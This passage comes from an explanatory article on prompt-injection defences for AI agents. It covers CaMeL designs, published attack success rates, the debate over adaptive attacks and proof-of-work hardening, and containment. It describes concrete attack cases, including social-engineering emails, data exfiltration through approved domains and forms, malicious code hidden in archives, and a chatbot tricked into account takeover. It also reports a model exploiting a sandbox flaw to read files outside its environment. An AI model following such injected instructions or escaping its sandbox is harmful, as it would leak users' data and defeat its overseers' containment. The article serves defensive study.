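Each of these designs makes the agent less capable. A database agent that never shows query results to its model can't judge whether it has found enough to answer the question. For a coding agent, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider hides third-party code and documentation and provides only a strictly formatted description of the functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Willison wondered whether even this was safe, since an attacker could name a function run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, which refers to a command that deletes files.

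Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It reduced agents' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Success falls partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, which better models do better. Thirteen points is still a lot to lose on ordinary work, so builders have most reason to accept the loss where a successful attack would do serious damage.

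Planning ahead may not work at all for some jobs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual LLM idea to agents that operate a computer. In some tasks, the planner can't determine the next step without seeing untrusted content, and showing it that content would break the isolation. Meta also expects its rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background jobs where stopping for human approval would be disruptive.

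### Limits that builders adopted for other reasons

Many companies had already restricted their agents by 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 systems in production or pilot use. It also drew on interviews with 20 teams, 16 of which used workflows with predefined steps. Among the systems with data on each question, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 92.5% served people rather than other software.

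Breunig, whom the researchers thank for his feedback, wrote about these figures in December 2025. He wrongly described all of the roughly 300 respondents as having agents in production, but he was right about the main finding, that companies had kept their agents short and simple because they couldn't make more ambitious ones reliable. He expected successful teams to start with a narrow scope, earn their users' trust and then expand.

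Neither the step limits nor the human audience was a defence against injection. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. They got security indirectly, from choices such as making an agent read-only. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieved confidential data.

Some of these habits help. An agent that can only read can't delete a database, and a person who approves each action may notice a strange one. A ten-step limit does much less, because the email theft described earlier took only three tool calls. Delivering output to a person doesn't stop a leak, as EchoLeak showed. Builders who relax these limits as their agents become more reliable may unknowingly remove protection against prompt injection.

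## Whether training, filters and testing can stop injected instructions

Every limit on an agent makes it somewhat less useful, so builders would rather have a model that ignores injected instructions. Developers train their models to resist attacks. They also filter what agents read and do, and test them against simulated attackers. By the developers' own measurements, attacks succeed much less often than they did in 2025.

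Willison accepts that attacks have become harder but doesn't accept that this makes agents safe. In his June 2025 post on the lethal trifecta, he complained about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he called a failing grade in web application security. An attacker who gets through one time in twenty can keep trying until an attack works. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved. The dispute is over how much power a builder can safely give an agent while some attacks still work.

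### Current attack rates

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany their models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved more on injection than on any other part of its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main figures, including results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August update. In February, VentureBeat reported on Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

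| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
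| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.8% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. One model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks succeeded when it operated a screen, even with safeguards on. A single attack success rate is therefore of little use to a builder unless the test resembles their own product.

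Rates from different companies are also hard to compare. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic relied on its own browser tests and Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

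These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and rates have been changing with each release, so builders should look up the exact version they use. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described it as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. The card for Fable 5.2 also has its own section on injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

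### How repeated attempts change a low rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a defence that stops 95% of attacks, p is 0.05, so an attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 92% in 50, and more than 99% in 100. Cutting p to 0.001 lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%.

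Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's error can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Using the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% within a hundred, which badly overstates the risk.

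The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half, the average would be 5%, but even a hundred attempts on each target would break only half of them. This lowers the risk from repeated attempts for the average builder, but not for one whose agent is in the weaker half. The formula can also understate the risk when an attacker learns from each failure.

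### The case that the remaining risk is manageable

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will lie to that worker, and some of the lies will work. Companies limit the loss from any one mistake by setting rules, capping refunds and flagging suspicious messages, rather than demanding staff nobody can fool. On this view, builders should expect an agent's defences to fail sometimes and limit the harm when they do.

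Early injections were often blunt commands, which newer models mostly ignore. The most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. OpenAI gives the example of an email that looks like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and says the assistant is authorized to process employee records. It worked half the time in a 2025 test. OpenAI says filters that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

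OpenAI therefore also checks what leaves the system. It says that most attacks it sees try to make ChatGPT send a secret from the conversation to an outsider, and that most of these fail because the model refuses. When an attack fools the model, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

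Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check. In "auto mode", a separate model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that go beyond the task or seem to come from hostile content. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this mode with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models running auto mode. One of the people behind Claude Code said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

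An assistant also resisted injected instructions in a public contest. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The defence was modest, since the assistant's instructions simply told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Anthropic has since improved the model.

### The case that it is not

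Attacks could succeed against auto mode even though all 720 attempts failed. If 0.4% of attacks got past it, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about 6% of the time. At that 0.4% rate, an attacker with a hundred attempts would have a one-in-three chance of getting through at least once. The 720 attempts also shared 72 scenarios, so they were less varied than the total suggests. Willison likewise says a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded in the email contest.

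The more serious objection is that a low attack success rate in developers' own tests against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against a determined opponent. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

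Developers have since made their tests tougher. Anthropic tests its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques, and TechRepublic describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The results in the table are therefore better evidence than most of what defenders had in 2025. But Anthropic's attacker uses techniques already known to be effective, so its results don't show how the agent would handle a new one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested jailbreaks, found that the models blocked nearly all attacks based on fixed disguises. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive, so adapting an attack can still work, though it is harder against newer models.

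In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a different kind of attack, which made Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, execute malicious code hidden in a downloaded archive. By his count, it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result from Trajectory Labs, but it would have compromised the user's machine just as much as an injection.

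The evidence supports the developers' view of the trend and Willison's view of what to do about it. A low attack rate may be acceptable for an assistant whose worst mistake is a bad summary, but an agent that can empty a bank account needs a limit that still works when an injection succeeds. OpenAI's refund caps are based on the same reasoning.

### Breunig's proof-of-work argument

If neither side can rule out further attacks, the defender could try to find them first. Breunig considered this approach for ordinary software in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026). Anthropic had just given Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to makers of critical software so they could repair their systems, while withholding it from the public.

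Breunig's evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran Mythos and other models through a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten runs, and no other model completed it. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $12,500 for Mythos, so each success cost roughly $42,000 on average. AISI also found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew.

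Breunig drew a "brutally simple" rule from this: to harden a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will. He compared this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency systems reward raw computation. He expected developers to add a hardening phase after writing and reviewing code, in which a model looks for exploits until the money runs out. He also expected widely used open-source software to benefit, because many companies could pay to secure the same code, though he noted that attackers would spend more on attacking it too.

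Breunig's argument holds on the condition, which Breunig stated, that models keep finding exploits as spending rises. AISI's test measured how well models attack a network, but not how much safer a network becomes after its owner pays for the same search for exploits.

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, rejected the proof-of-work analogy in a post that doesn't name Breunig. Enough computation will always solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but he argued that a search for bugs runs out of useful new paths through the code, and then the model's intelligence becomes the limit. His example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that a reader can find only by connecting three separate facts about the code. Weak models sometimes flag one or two of them, but in his tests they never understood how the facts combined, and he thinks no number of further runs would help. He expects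 the advantage to go to whoever gets better models sooner.

AISI's results fit both arguments. Larger token budgets helped, as Breunig said, but the other models failed with the same budget that was enough for Mythos. Extra tokens seem to help most once a model is good enough to use them.

### Whether the argument carries over to prompt injection

Breunig wrote about flaws in code and didn't apply his rule to injection, but part of the rule fits. His hardening phase is much like the process in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company describes using reinforcement learning to build an automated attacker for its browser agent, so that it can find and patch working exploits before criminals use them.

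But training a model to refuse an attack achieves less than fixing a bug in a program. Once a programmer adds a missing check, no attacker can exploit its absence again, so the benefits of spending on repairs accumulate. If a developer trains a model to refuse one malicious email, an attacker can reword it. Ye and colleagues, in a passage that Willison quotes, expect "a perpetual whack-a-mole game". Training does carry over to some new wordings, or Claude would not have done so well on scenarios Anthropic hadn't seen, but the developer can never be sure that no wording will still work.

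Antirez's argument also applies only partly to prompt injection. He expects a search for bugs to eventually stop turning up new ones. A search for injections may never reach that point, because a program has a limited number of meaningful paths, while a stranger can write an email in endless ways. His emphasis on better models holds up well, since attack rates on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

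Defending against injection also costs more than attempting it. Irarrázaval spent $500 on tokens to process his 6,000 hostile emails, or about eight cents each, while the senders could write them for almost nothing. A defender can spend more to lower the rate of successful injections, but no amount of spending would justify giving the agent powers that would be dangerous if misused.

### Containing an injection that succeeds

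The six design patterns and the Rule of Two restrict which powers an agent combines, while containment restricts what the running program can reach. Containment matters more as models improve, because a more capable model can also do more when it follows an attacker's instructions.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that keeps an agent away from the rest of a computer. Rehberger recommends one for any coding agent that runs unattended, and Willison trusts sandboxes more than auto mode because fixed rules enforce them. Some products that look sandboxed rely on weaker checks. Snowflake's Cortex agent ran certain commands without approval because its makers had listed them as safe, and an injection in a code repository hid a harmful command inside one of them. Real sandboxes can also have flaws, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files outside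 its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files a builder puts inside it for the agent to work on.

Restricting network access can stop those files from leaving. Builders usually do this with a list of approved domains, which fails if an approved domain accepts data from anyone. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could contact Anthropic's own servers, so researchers at PromptArmor had it upload a user's files there under the attacker's account. The email product Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and an email containing injected instructions used a form to collect the contents of dozens of private messages. Willison described both in January 2026. EchoLeak had used the same weakness a year earlier. Builders need to ask what each approved domain does with the data it receives, and a strict enough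 list may cut the agent off from sites it needs.

Limited credentials reduce what a hijacked agent can do in other systems. Rehberger advises keeping personal folders, login keys and cloud passwords out of the agent's reach. Google says its Gemini Spark assistant never sees the user's credentials directly. This prevents an attacker from using an injection to steal a password, but the attacker may not need to steal it if the surrounding software still uses it whenever the agent makes a request. Meta let its support chatbot attach a new email address to an Instagram account, and hackers took over prominent accounts by asking it to do so. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection. The bot needed a narrower permission or a check that it couldn't skip.

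Human approval is the most flexible check, because a person can notice that a permitted action makes no sense, but it is unreliable when requests are frequent. Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, which makes it a better check on routine requests than a tired person. Approval probably works better when requests are rare and specific, as with Safe Url, which shows the user the information about to be sent, though the user still has to recognise that it shouldn't be.
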